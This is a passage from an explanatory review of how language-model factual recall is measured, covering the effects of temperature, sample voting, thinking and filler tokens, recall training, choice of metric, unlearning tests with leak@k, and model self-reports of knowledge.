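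### Tests that found almost no change

ElephantBench, the set of questions on which sources disagree, gave a very different result. Pan and colleagues ran four models on all 1,094 questions at T = 0 and again at T = 1, and kept every other setting the same:

| Model | Complete recall, T = 0, % | Complete recall, T = 1, % | Failed recall, T = 0, % | Failed recall, T = 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 15.8 | 16.0 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
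| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.9 | 20.7 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3 | 11.8 | 30.4 | 29.5 |

The largest difference in complete recall, 0.46 points for Gemma, amounts to five questions. Complete failures were slightly more common at T = 1 for three of the four models, by 1.4 points at most. Repeating a run can change a score by more than the temperature did. Qwen 3.6 35B also ran at T = 1 in the main results, and its complete recall was 17.0 per cent there and 16.0 per cent in this comparison.

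The sampling settings probably kept some of the models from choosing very unlikely tokens. Pan and colleagues list settings that limited the choice to the 20 most probable tokens for the Qwen models and the 64 most probable for Gemma. For all three models, the settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about 5 per cent of the probability. But gpt-oss-120b had no such probability cut-off, and its complete recall hardly changed either, so the cut-offs can't be the whole explanation.

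A third test counted how many facts a model states when asked for all it can give about a topic. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) used Hu and colleagues' method for extracting a large collection of facts from a model, but limited it to small topics. They call the results miniGPTKBs. For ancient Babylon, they asked GPT-4.1 mini for all the facts it could give about King Hammurabi, then did the same for each new entity it named, until no new entities appeared.

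Ten runs at T = 0 averaged 1,670 entities and 11,671 facts, and ten runs at T = 1 averaged 1,706 and 11,920. The higher temperature added about 2 per cent to both, well within the variation between runs.

Runs at T = 0 differed from each other almost as much as runs at T = 1. On average, two runs shared 33 per cent of the entities on their combined list at T = 0 and 32 per cent at T = 1, so about half of the entities in either run also appeared in the other. Some mismatches were only differences of wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also counted very similar names as matches, the agreement rose to 58 per cent at T = 0 and 57 per cent at T = 1.

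Greedy decoding should have made the runs at T = 0 identical, but a commercial service may still produce different outputs, probably because tiny numerical differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The extraction method then magnifies the difference. If the model never mentions an entity during a run, the method never queries it about that entity or about anything that entity would have led to. For example, only two of ten runs at T = 0 produced any facts about the Celestial Bull. Results for popular entities were more stable, with an overlap of 51 per cent for the most popular quarter of entities listed in Wikidata, compared with 22 per cent for entities not found there.

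A temperature of 1 therefore neither increased the number of facts nor made the runs noticeably less alike. Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the facts were true, so the extra 2 per cent could be true, false or a mixture. Their result shows that a single list at T = 0 leaves out much of what the same model would state on another run.

### Starting from failures

Fastowski and colleagues started from correct answers, whereas Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions*, started from questions that a model had got wrong. They asked each question three times at random temperatures between 0.1 and 1.0 and kept it only if all three answers were wrong. They then asked it again, adding to the prompt a related fact that didn't contain the answer. For example, one question was in what year the team owned by Tom Gores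 won the championship, and the added fact named the owner of a different team, the Greenville Drive. The model also had to judge the added fact true three times, as a sign that it already knew the fact.

With this kind of added fact, Llama 3.1 8B's first answer was correct most often at a temperature of 0.5, for 18.8 per cent of the questions. When Yan and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere among ten candidates, the best temperature rose to 0.8, which makes sense because a more varied list is more likely to include the right answer. Both scores dropped significantly at temperatures above 1.0. The test covers only one model and one kind of added fact, so these exact temperatures may not be best elsewhere.

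Some of the 18.8 per cent may come from chance rather than the added fact. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of failing three times in a row. Many such questions would enter the test, and the model would answer about a fifth of them correctly on the next attempt even if the prompt stayed the same. Asking the failed questions again without the added fact would show how many of the correct answers come from chance.

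### Why the results differ

The choice of questions alone can make temperature look harmful, helpful or irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 40 of them the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong answers have 0.3 and 0.2. The other 60 are like the question about Oasis, with a wrong answer at 0.5, the correct one at 0.3 and another wrong one at 0.2. The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers:

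| Questions tested | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 answered correctly at T = 0 | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| The 60 answered wrongly at T = 0 | 0 | 30 | 32 |
| All 100 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

A researcher who tests only the 40 questions, as Fastowski and colleagues did, finds that accuracy is halved at T = 1. One who tests only the 60, roughly as Yan and colleagues did, finds that sampling recovers almost a third of the missing answers. One who tests all 100, as Pan and colleagues did, finds a drop of 2 points and could easily mistake it for noise, because the 18 answers gained nearly offset the 20 lost.

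The ElephantBench totals could also hide such changes, because Pan and colleagues used a statistical test that checks only whether gains and losses were equally common.

Selection can't explain everything, since a model could also have kept nearly all of its correct answers at T = 1. The temperature range matters too: Fastowski and colleagues went up to 2, while the ElephantBench and Babylon comparisons stopped at 1. When there is a long tail of wrong answers, most of the harm comes above 1, where Yan and colleagues also saw their scores drop. Fastowski and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Renze and Guven (2024), who found no significant effect of temperature on accuracy between 0 and 1.6. But Renze and Guven studied problem solving, where a model may be able to recover from a badly chosen word.

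The form of the answer also differs. On ElephantBench, the models could think before replying in up to three sentences, and another model judged the meaning of the reply. An unusual word early in such a reply seldom changes the date it gives, whereas a single odd choice in a five-token reply can make the answer wrong. The Babylon comparison didn't score accuracy, so an invented deity counted as much as a real one.

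Anyone measuring how temperature affects recall should therefore test every question, whether or not the model first answered it correctly, and report the gains and losses separately.

### Voting over samples

The one clear use of a temperature above zero is to produce varied answers for a vote. Khalil and Mourad did this at T = 0.7 in the LM-KBC contest. Their score was about the same at any temperature between 0.3 and 1.3, but only after they refitted the thresholds for how often an answer must recur.

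Refitting the threshold matters because temperature changes how often each answer appears. In the Oasis example, the Haçienda makes up 66 per cent of samples at T = 0.5 and 50 per cent at T = 1. A system that keeps only answers that reach at least 60 per cent of samples would give the Haçienda at the lower temperature and nothing at the higher one. Lowering the threshold to 45 per cent at T = 1 would make the system give the Haçienda again. The sweep thus shows that a system can be adjusted to work about equally well over a wide range of temperatures, even though its samples change.

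Very low temperatures, however, hurt performance because the 64 samples became nearly identical, so the vote was little better than a single answer. Khalil and Mourad call the benefit of combining samples small, although their contest score rose from 0.622 with 8 samples per question to 0.629 with 24 and 0.660 with 64. They had also changed the prompt for companies by the time they used 64 samples, so the last increase is not due to sampling alone.

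A fuller comparison comes from the previous edition of the contest. Albert-Roulhac (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*, used Qwen3 8B at T = 1 and compared a single sample with a combination of 20. These are the F1 scores on the validation questions when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Relation | One sample | 20 samples combined |
|---|---|---|
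| Land borders of a country | 0.767 | 0.794 |
| Stock exchanges of a company | 0.426 | 0.491 |
| City of death | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Area of a place | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Winners of an award | 0.036 | 0.075 |
| All questions | 0.331 | 0.378 |

The score rose for every relation, but the best way to combine the samples varied. For land borders, the best rule kept only countries that appeared in at least 80 per cent of the samples. For award winners, it kept any name that appeared in at least 10 per cent, or two of the 20 samples. The median worked best for areas and the mean for seating capacities. Albert-Roulhac chose these rules using the same questions as the final scores, though with separate samples, and acknowledges that this may overstate the gains.

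A single random sample is also a weak baseline, because it includes the errors that sampling adds. A vote over many samples may mostly undo those errors. In *Inside-Out*, a vote over 1,000 samples was less than a percentage point more accurate than greedy decoding, and a single random sample was right far less often than either. A temperature of 1 can therefore substantially lower the accuracy of single answers from small models, even on questions that weren't selected for being answered correctly.

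Sampling most clearly uncovers facts when the answer is a long list. For award winners, combining 20 samples instead of using a single answer raised the share of true winners found from 2.7 to 6.9 per cent. The share of named people who had really won fell only from 70.5 to 63.2 per cent. Finding 6.9 per cent of winners is still very little, and according to Albert-Roulhac, using more than 20 samples did not raise the score for awards any further.

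Repetition can also make such lists more consistent between attempts. Giordano and Razniewski made three separate lists of Babylonian entities, each containing only entities that appeared in every one of three runs at T = 0. Agreement between these lists was 75 per cent, compared with 58 per cent between single runs. The lists were also shorter, with between 564 and 689 entities, compared with about 1,670 in a single run. This method would not remove an error that the model makes in every run.

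The model named more award winners when asked different questions than when sampled more times. Albert-Roulhac had the model write ten narrower questions about each award, such as questions about winners in a particular decade or from outside Europe, and drew 20 samples for each. With reasoning on, this raised the share of winners found from 5.5 to 11.8 per cent, but the share of the people it named who had won fell from 18.2 to 14.1 per cent.

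A narrower question doesn't always help. Qwen3 8B named Gerty Cori in all five attempts when asked for the winners of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, but in none of five when asked for only the female winners. Still, changing the question can make different names more likely, whereas changing the temperature only makes the token probabilities from one prompt more or less even. Similarly, Khalil and Mourad found that giving each sample from their instruction-tuned model a different hint, such as to go round a country's borders clockwise, led to more useful disagreement between the answers than changing the temperature.

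## Does thinking before the answer retrieve facts or infer them?

When a model thinks before it answers, the text it generates becomes part of the input for the answer. If asked where Oasis played their first gig, it might write that the band came from Manchester before naming a venue. Thinking often raises accuracy even on questions like this, which require no reasoning. The model may be retrieving the answer, inferring it from other facts or making a better guess, and only retrieval would show that it already had the answer stored.

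### Why thinking might not help

Thinking helps when a question has several steps, because the model can write down the intermediate answers. For example, FRAMES, a set of multi-step questions, asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Once a model has written "1973", it only has to recall the band's album from that year. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a simplified network needs no more capacity for a multi-step question than for a single-step one if it writes out the intermediate steps. But the Oasis question has only one step, so there is no intermediate answer to write down.

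There is also a limit on what thinking can add. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express it as

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where c is the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model and R its response after any amount of thinking. I measures how much information one thing carries about another. Thinking only processes what the model already contains, so it can't create information about the answer. The model may still contain information that it doesn't use when it answers at once, and thinking could then help. The limit doesn't separate retrieval from inference, however, because related facts can also carry information about an answer.

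### The same models with thinking on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models that let users switch thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Both modes use the same parameters, so a difference between their answers can't come from what the model has stored. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covered the same four relations as in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

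Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that the same model hardly ever gave without it. To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative gains and gave each k a weight of k:

Ω = Σₖ k × (onₖ − offₖ) / offₖ ÷ Σₖ k

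Here onₖ and offₖ are pass@k with and without thinking. Ω was higher for weaker models, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. But Ω measures relative gain, so the same rise in percentage points counts for more when a model starts from a lower score. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent is a relative gain of 50 per cent, while a rise from 40 to 45 per cent is a gain of only 12.5 per cent. In addition, about three-quarters of the weight falls on values of k above 50, where a wider range of guesses can raise the score.

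The researchers found no sign that thinking helped more with questions that SimpleQA-Verified labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. It should help more with multi-step questions if it works mainly by breaking questions into steps. However, there were few questions of either kind (about 90 per cent of the dataset is single-step), and the estimates were imprecise.

### Filler in place of thoughts

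A model runs its whole network for each token it generates, so thinking gives it more computation as well as more text. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The table shows the accuracy of single answers. Its last row leaves out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so the comparison with real thinking is approximate.

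| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified, % | EntityQuestions, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated "Let me think." | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own thoughts | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Meaningless text thus produced most of the gain when the model answered only once. Over many samples, it helped clearly less than real thinking, which suggests that the content of the thoughts matters more for answers the model rarely gives.

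Repeating "Let me think." worked better than inserting it only once, so some of the gain comes from the extra computation. The researchers used the single insertion as a control, since the model might do better in thinking mode simply because its developers trained it mostly in that mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance generally improved as filler increased to 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384.

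Asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after thinking. Its thoughts only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 after repeated filler text, but not after a single "Let me think." One question is weak evidence, because a model that gives two neighbouring years similar probability will sometimes produce the right one by chance.

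Filler can also support inference. Early studies found that it didn't help models that hadn't been trained to use it, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that it helped recent models with multi-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent with 300 tokens of counting as filler. A model can therefore carry out some steps without writing them down, so a gain from filler doesn't show that it was retrieving a single fact.

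### Related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the thoughts helps. They used another model to extract every factual statement from the thoughts, then removed statements that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's final answer. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining list with thinking off recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking, and worked considerably better than giving it an equally long text repeating that there was no factual information. The list helped even more when it replaced the model's thoughts with thinking on, and on EntityQuestions it then matched full thinking with far less text.

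With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its earlier thinking, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It again named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named Prithvi, the seventh king.

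They call this effect factual priming, by analogy with the way one idea can bring a related one to a person's mind. The Nepal example combines retrieval with inference. By listing nine kings and continuing to the tenth, the model works out which king the question means, but it must still recall Birendra's name. A question such as who wrote a particular book has no such list to count through.

The extracted facts could also have revealed the answer, because the researchers kept statements that mentioned it in another context. When they removed every statement that mentioned the answer, the gain shrank, but the facts still worked clearly better than the filler. Related facts therefore help even when they don't mention the answer. They might make a stored fact easier to retrieve or narrow down the plausible answers.

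### When the recalled facts are false

A model can also recall something false while it thinks and then build on it. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact extracted from the thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was correct 41.4 per cent of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

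Hard questions could explain these gaps, since a model that knows little about a subject will make more mistakes in both its thinking and its answer. The researchers therefore compared passages about the same question. They used only questions that had at least ten passages of each kind and that the model got right some of the time but not always. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after clean thinking and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

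If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly 50 per cent of the time after clean thinking is answered correctly 42 per cent of the time after false facts. This relative loss is much smaller than in the pooled figures, so much of the original gap probably came from differences in question difficulty. Chance can also push the slope below 1. With only ten clean passages, some questions will have a high clean accuracy by luck, and their accuracy after false facts will tend to be lower even if false facts do no harm. The average difference between the two accuracies would be a better test. To show that false facts cause wrong answers, researchers would also need to insert them into otherwise clean thinking.

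Choosing only passages whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent. But choosing them depends on web searches, and a system that can search the web could look up the answer itself.

### Encoded and unencoded facts

WikiProfile gives more direct evidence about retrieval because it separately tests whether a model encodes a fact. If thinking retrieves facts, it should help with encoded facts and do little for the rest. Calderon and colleagues report that models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but didn't know without thinking. For unencoded facts, they give 5 to 15 per cent in a figure caption and 5 to 20 per cent in the text. The wider range fits their detailed results better, as the table shows. The table's percentages come from the published shares of each profile.

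| Model | How it thinks | Encoded facts recovered, % | Unencoded facts recovered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | trained to think | 64 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | trained to think | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini | trained to think | 52 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted to think | 34 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | prompted to think | 21 | 2 |

The figures for unencoded facts rest on small numbers. For Gemini 3 Pro, 16 per cent is about 6 facts out of 40.

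Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking also helps by making answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by chance. They counted how many of a model's eight answers to each question were correct. In most of the models trained to think, thinking made the model more likely to be right nearly every time, which greater variety can't explain. The three larger Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right consistently. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although the models differ in other ways too.

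Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues describe how a model that has never stored the Oasis fact might still name the Boardwalk. It could recall that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands often played there. A model retrieving the stored fact might write the same sentences before answering, so we couldn't tell from the thoughts whether the model had retrieved the answer or inferred it.

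The researchers favour retrieval because the questions need only one step and because recovery depends so strongly on whether the model has encoded the fact. They acknowledge that inference would produce some of the same dependence, since a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably lacks the related facts too. The scoring also widens the gap in recovery between encoded and unencoded facts. If a fact is encoded, the model may already answer three of the four questions that test knowing correctly, so thinking has to fix only one answer, while the model has probably failed more of them if the fact is unencoded.

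A fairer comparison would match encoded and unencoded facts by popularity and by how many questions the model answered correctly without thinking. Still, the difference is large for every model in the table, and retrieval is the simplest explanation for most of it.

Calderon and colleagues also conclude that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from little-viewed pages and by 11.3 points for facts from much-viewed ones. But without thinking, the model had failed to recall more of the facts from little-viewed pages, so there was more room for improvement. Thinking recovered about 55 per cent of the failures on little-viewed pages and about 73 per cent on much-viewed ones, so rare facts remained harder to retrieve.

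For GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, possibly because a model can turn a reverse question into several direct ones. To find the band that first played at the Boardwalk, it could list Manchester bands and recall where each one first played. This would combine search with retrieval of a stored fact, and the model wouldn't need to have learned the fact in reverse.

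### More answers or better answers

Thinking can raise accuracy just by making a model more willing to answer. Zhao and colleagues compared models with thinking on and off (or, for GPT-5, at its minimal setting) on 800 SimpleQA questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. The last two columns are calculated from their results and leave out questions that the model declined:

| Model | Correct, thinking off, % | Correct, thinking on, % | Correct when it answered, off, % | Correct when it answered, on, % |
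|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 45 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |

When thinking before the answer, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, as one would expect if thinking retrieved facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its accuracy, but its answers were hardly more reliable, so much of its gain may come from attempting more questions. The filler and related-facts experiments used the same model, and some of their gains could have the same cause, because pass@k counts a refusal as a failure.

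Once a model was already thinking, making it think longer improved accuracy little or not at all for most of the 14 models tested, and sometimes led to many more errors. For gpt-oss-20b, going from low to high effort raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points, and 95 per cent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", supported by invented details, and the answer was still wrong.

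### Training models to search their memory

Developers usually train models to think by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which may not teach the models to recall facts well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 60.1 to 61.2 per cent, but didn't help with mathematics. Without thinking, the model scored 45.2 per cent on TriviaQA.

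They then trained the model on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each question, and the training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. An exactly correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a longer answer containing the correct one earned 0.5. These are the scores on questions not used in training:

| Test | Before training, % | After training, % |
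|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The improvement on SimpleQA was so small that it could be due to chance. The model improved less when trained to imitate its own correct attempts, reaching 63.8 per cent on TriviaQA.

The model may not have learned to think better. The average length of its thoughts on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in what the thoughts contained. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling". Ma and Hewitt remark that the trained model sometimes seems just to guess more accurately.

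Similar training works without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct immediate answers to single-step questions. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63.5 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA and from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent on Natural Questions, but again there was no gain on SimpleQA. Before training, the models could usually reach the same answers within 256 attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce, although it may also have taught them what kind of answer each test expects.

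The gain that Ma and Hewitt found could therefore come partly from better immediate recall. To find out, they could have the trained model answer without thinking and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Does a fact found by thinking count as known?

On the view that models hold many facts they fail to state, a model that retrieves a fact by thinking already held it but could not access it without thinking. But a correct answer after thinking does not prove retrieval, because the model may have inferred the answer.

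If knowing a fact means stating it reliably, then a model that reliably states a fact when it thinks knows that fact. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 knew 62 per cent of the facts without thinking and 84 per cent in at least one of the two modes. Someone who uses the model with thinking off gets only the 62 per cent, so reports of what a model knows should specify whether thinking was on.

If some correct answers are guesses, those given after thinking call for more caution, because thinking gives a model more opportunity to reason from clues. A model that names the Boardwalk only because many Manchester bands played there has made a good guess. But a model that recalls when someone was born and died can soundly deduce their age at death without having stored it. It would be odd to say that the model doesn't know the age, but its answer isn't evidence that the age itself was in its parameters.

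## How to read a recall result

Researchers can test one model on the same four facts and report 25, 50, 59 or 75 per cent, depending on what they ask and how they count. Suppose they draw eight answers to each question and get these numbers of correct ones:

| Fact | Direct question | Reverse question | Completion of the source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 7 |
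| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model answers the direct questions correctly in 19 of 32 samples, a mean accuracy of 59 per cent. It answers correctly more than half the time for A and B, which are 50 per cent of the four facts, and at least once for A, B and C, which are 75 per cent. It also usually completes the source text correctly for A, B and C, so by WikiProfile's standard it encodes 75 per cent of the facts. Only fact A, or 25 per cent, gets mostly correct answers in both directions.

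### Which claim each measure supports

All of these scores are accurate, but they support different claims:

| Measure | Score here, % | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | probably 50 or 75 | The model gives this answer to this exact prompt | Whether another wording or a random sample would agree |
| Mean accuracy | 59 | Someone who reads one sampled answer per question can expect this share to be right | Which facts the model states reliably |
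| Majority correct | 50 | The model usually states these facts when asked this way | Whether it does so in other wordings or in reverse |
| Majority vote | 50 or 75 | A system that combines samples can find the answer | How often a single answer is right |
| Pass@8 | 75 | The model can produce the correct answer at these settings | Whether the answer was a guess |
| Source-like completion | 75 | The model can reproduce the fact close to its training form | Whether the passage gave the answer away, and whether a question would bring it out |
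| Majority correct in both directions | 25 | The model usually states the fact whichever entity the question asks for | Whether the failures come from storage or retrieval |
| Hidden-state classifier | needs internal states | Internal states help to separate right answers from wrong ones | Whether the model can state the fact, and whether the classifier learned some other cue |

"Majority correct" and "majority vote" can give different results for fact C. If its five wrong answers all differ, the correct answer wins the vote with only three samples. If four of the wrong answers agree, the correct answer loses. If a paper reports only a "majority" score without specifying which measure it used, the score in this example could therefore differ by 25 points.

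Eight samples also give only a rough estimate for any one fact. A model with a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly each time would get three or fewer of the eight right about one time in six, so fact C might belong with A and B. Such errors matter less for an average over 2,000 facts than for a claim about a single fact.

The right measure depends on what someone wants to find out. A user choosing a chatbot needs mean accuracy. A developer deciding whether a model needs more training data also needs the completions, which suggest that the model has stored fact C and has probably not stored fact D. A company that wants to keep a fact private needs pass@k with a large k, because even one correct answer in a hundred may be a failure.

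### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single correct answer can show that a model holds a fact if a guess was very unlikely to be right. A wrong answer shows much less, because the model might have answered correctly with a different prompt.

More samples help only with the prompt in use. If none of n independent samples is correct, the chance of a correct answer on each draw could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

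1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 31 per cent for the eight direct answers about fact D, and it falls to 3 per cent with 100 samples and 0.3 per cent with 1,000. We can't infer from any of these figures what would happen if the question were worded differently.

A test about Vietnam's provinces shows how misleading a single prompt can be. On 1 July 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, moved from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province to Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province such places belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question began with "after the 2025 reorganisation", and at least 20 models met that threshold.

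But when the question had no such opening, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of places. A test that used only the plain question would have concluded that they had never learned of the reform. Adding a recent month and year, without mentioning any change, was enough to bring six of the 20 models to 100 per cent. (The old province is not always a plain mistake, since a question that contains an old address can be read as asking about the old map.)

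Mentioning the reform can also make a model seem to know facts it doesn't. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the test, went from 0 to 43 per cent when the question named the reorganisation but stayed below 10 per cent when the question gave only a date. Phan and Nguyen suggest that the model guessed a plausible neighbouring province when the question mentioned a merger. They also asked about provinces that hadn't changed. With either wording, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some of those places to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. A prompt that helps a model state a fact therefore also needs to be tested on questions where it shouldn't change the answer.

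### Has a model forgotten what it was trained to forget?

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model stop producing particular facts, such as private details, while keeping the rest of its abilities. To show that it worked, researchers have to establish that the model no longer produces those facts, but most tests have used greedy decoding, which can miss a fact that the model would state in one sample out of fifty.

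Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a stricter measure. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how far it reveals the fact, and

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, Sₖ)

If an answer can only be right or wrong, this is the same as pass@k. The researchers drew 200 answers to each question and averaged the highest score over all possible batches of k. One of their tests, TOFU, asks about invented authors. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the facts and then applied several unlearning methods. These are the results at a temperature of 1, where an answer scores 1 if another model judges that it implies the correct one:

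| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| After unlearning with GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| After unlearning with NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| After unlearning with RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

In the second row of the table, a model that never saw these facts still reached 0.622 with 128 samples, because it had many chances to guess. Only a score above that level is evidence of remaining knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but this result suggests a more limited conclusion.

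By this comparison, NPO left some knowledge behind. Its leak@1 is 31 per cent of the way from the score of the model trained without the facts to that of the model trained on them, and its leak@128 is 47 per cent of the way. Repeated sampling therefore revealed more of the remaining knowledge than single answers did. But BLUR-NPO scored lower than the model trained without the facts at every k, so its rise from 0.109 to 0.552 as k increased is not evidence that it retained the facts.

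An example from a second test, based on news articles, has the same problem. The question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy answer was nonsense about debris, but one of 64 samples gave 669, as did one of 64 samples from a model that had never been trained on the article. The answer is not hard to guess because the question gives the old number.

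The researchers' own method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model, adds the most revealing answers to the material it should forget, and trains it again. The resulting model scored far below the model that was never trained on the facts. This is good evidence that the resulting model won't state the facts under these prompts, which may be all a company needs, but not that its parameters hold no trace of them. A model that lacked the facts would sometimes answer correctly by chance, so the training must have pushed this one away from the correct answers. Retraining it on half the facts and testing it on the other half, as Zheng and colleagues did, would better test whether they were erased.

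A model can also score zero because it no longer works properly. In a third test, on hazardous biology, a model treated with NPO got 26 per cent of four-option questions right at every setting, about what guessing would give. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. It wrote gibberish when asked to answer in its own words. Its failure to state a hazardous fact is therefore weak evidence that it no longer holds that fact.

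Top-p had a larger effect than temperature in these tests. It restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with more samples when temperature was 1 and p was 0.2, but it grew clearly when temperature was 0.2 and p was 1. A low p removes the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature would make more probable.

### Asking the model what it knows

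Asking a model whether it knows a fact takes much less computation than sampling hundreds of answers. People who test models as financial forecasters often rely on the model's own answer to this question, because they need to rule out "forecasts" of past share prices that the model already knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026.

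In one prompt, the model chooses the correct value from three or four options. Another lists each value twice, once as something the model claims to know and once as a guess. The accuracy figures exclude numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27 per cent of the remaining facts right.

GPT-5 chose the correct value for 76 per cent of these facts, but it claimed to know only 38 per cent of the full set. It was right about 61 per cent of the facts it said it did not know. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, and then chose the correct figure, $55.51.

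Some of that success is luck. Of the facts that GPT-5 said it did not know, it answered 75 per cent correctly for the period that its training seems to cover and 33 per cent for later ones. If it guesses equally well in both periods, it must have recognised about 63 per cent of those earlier facts.

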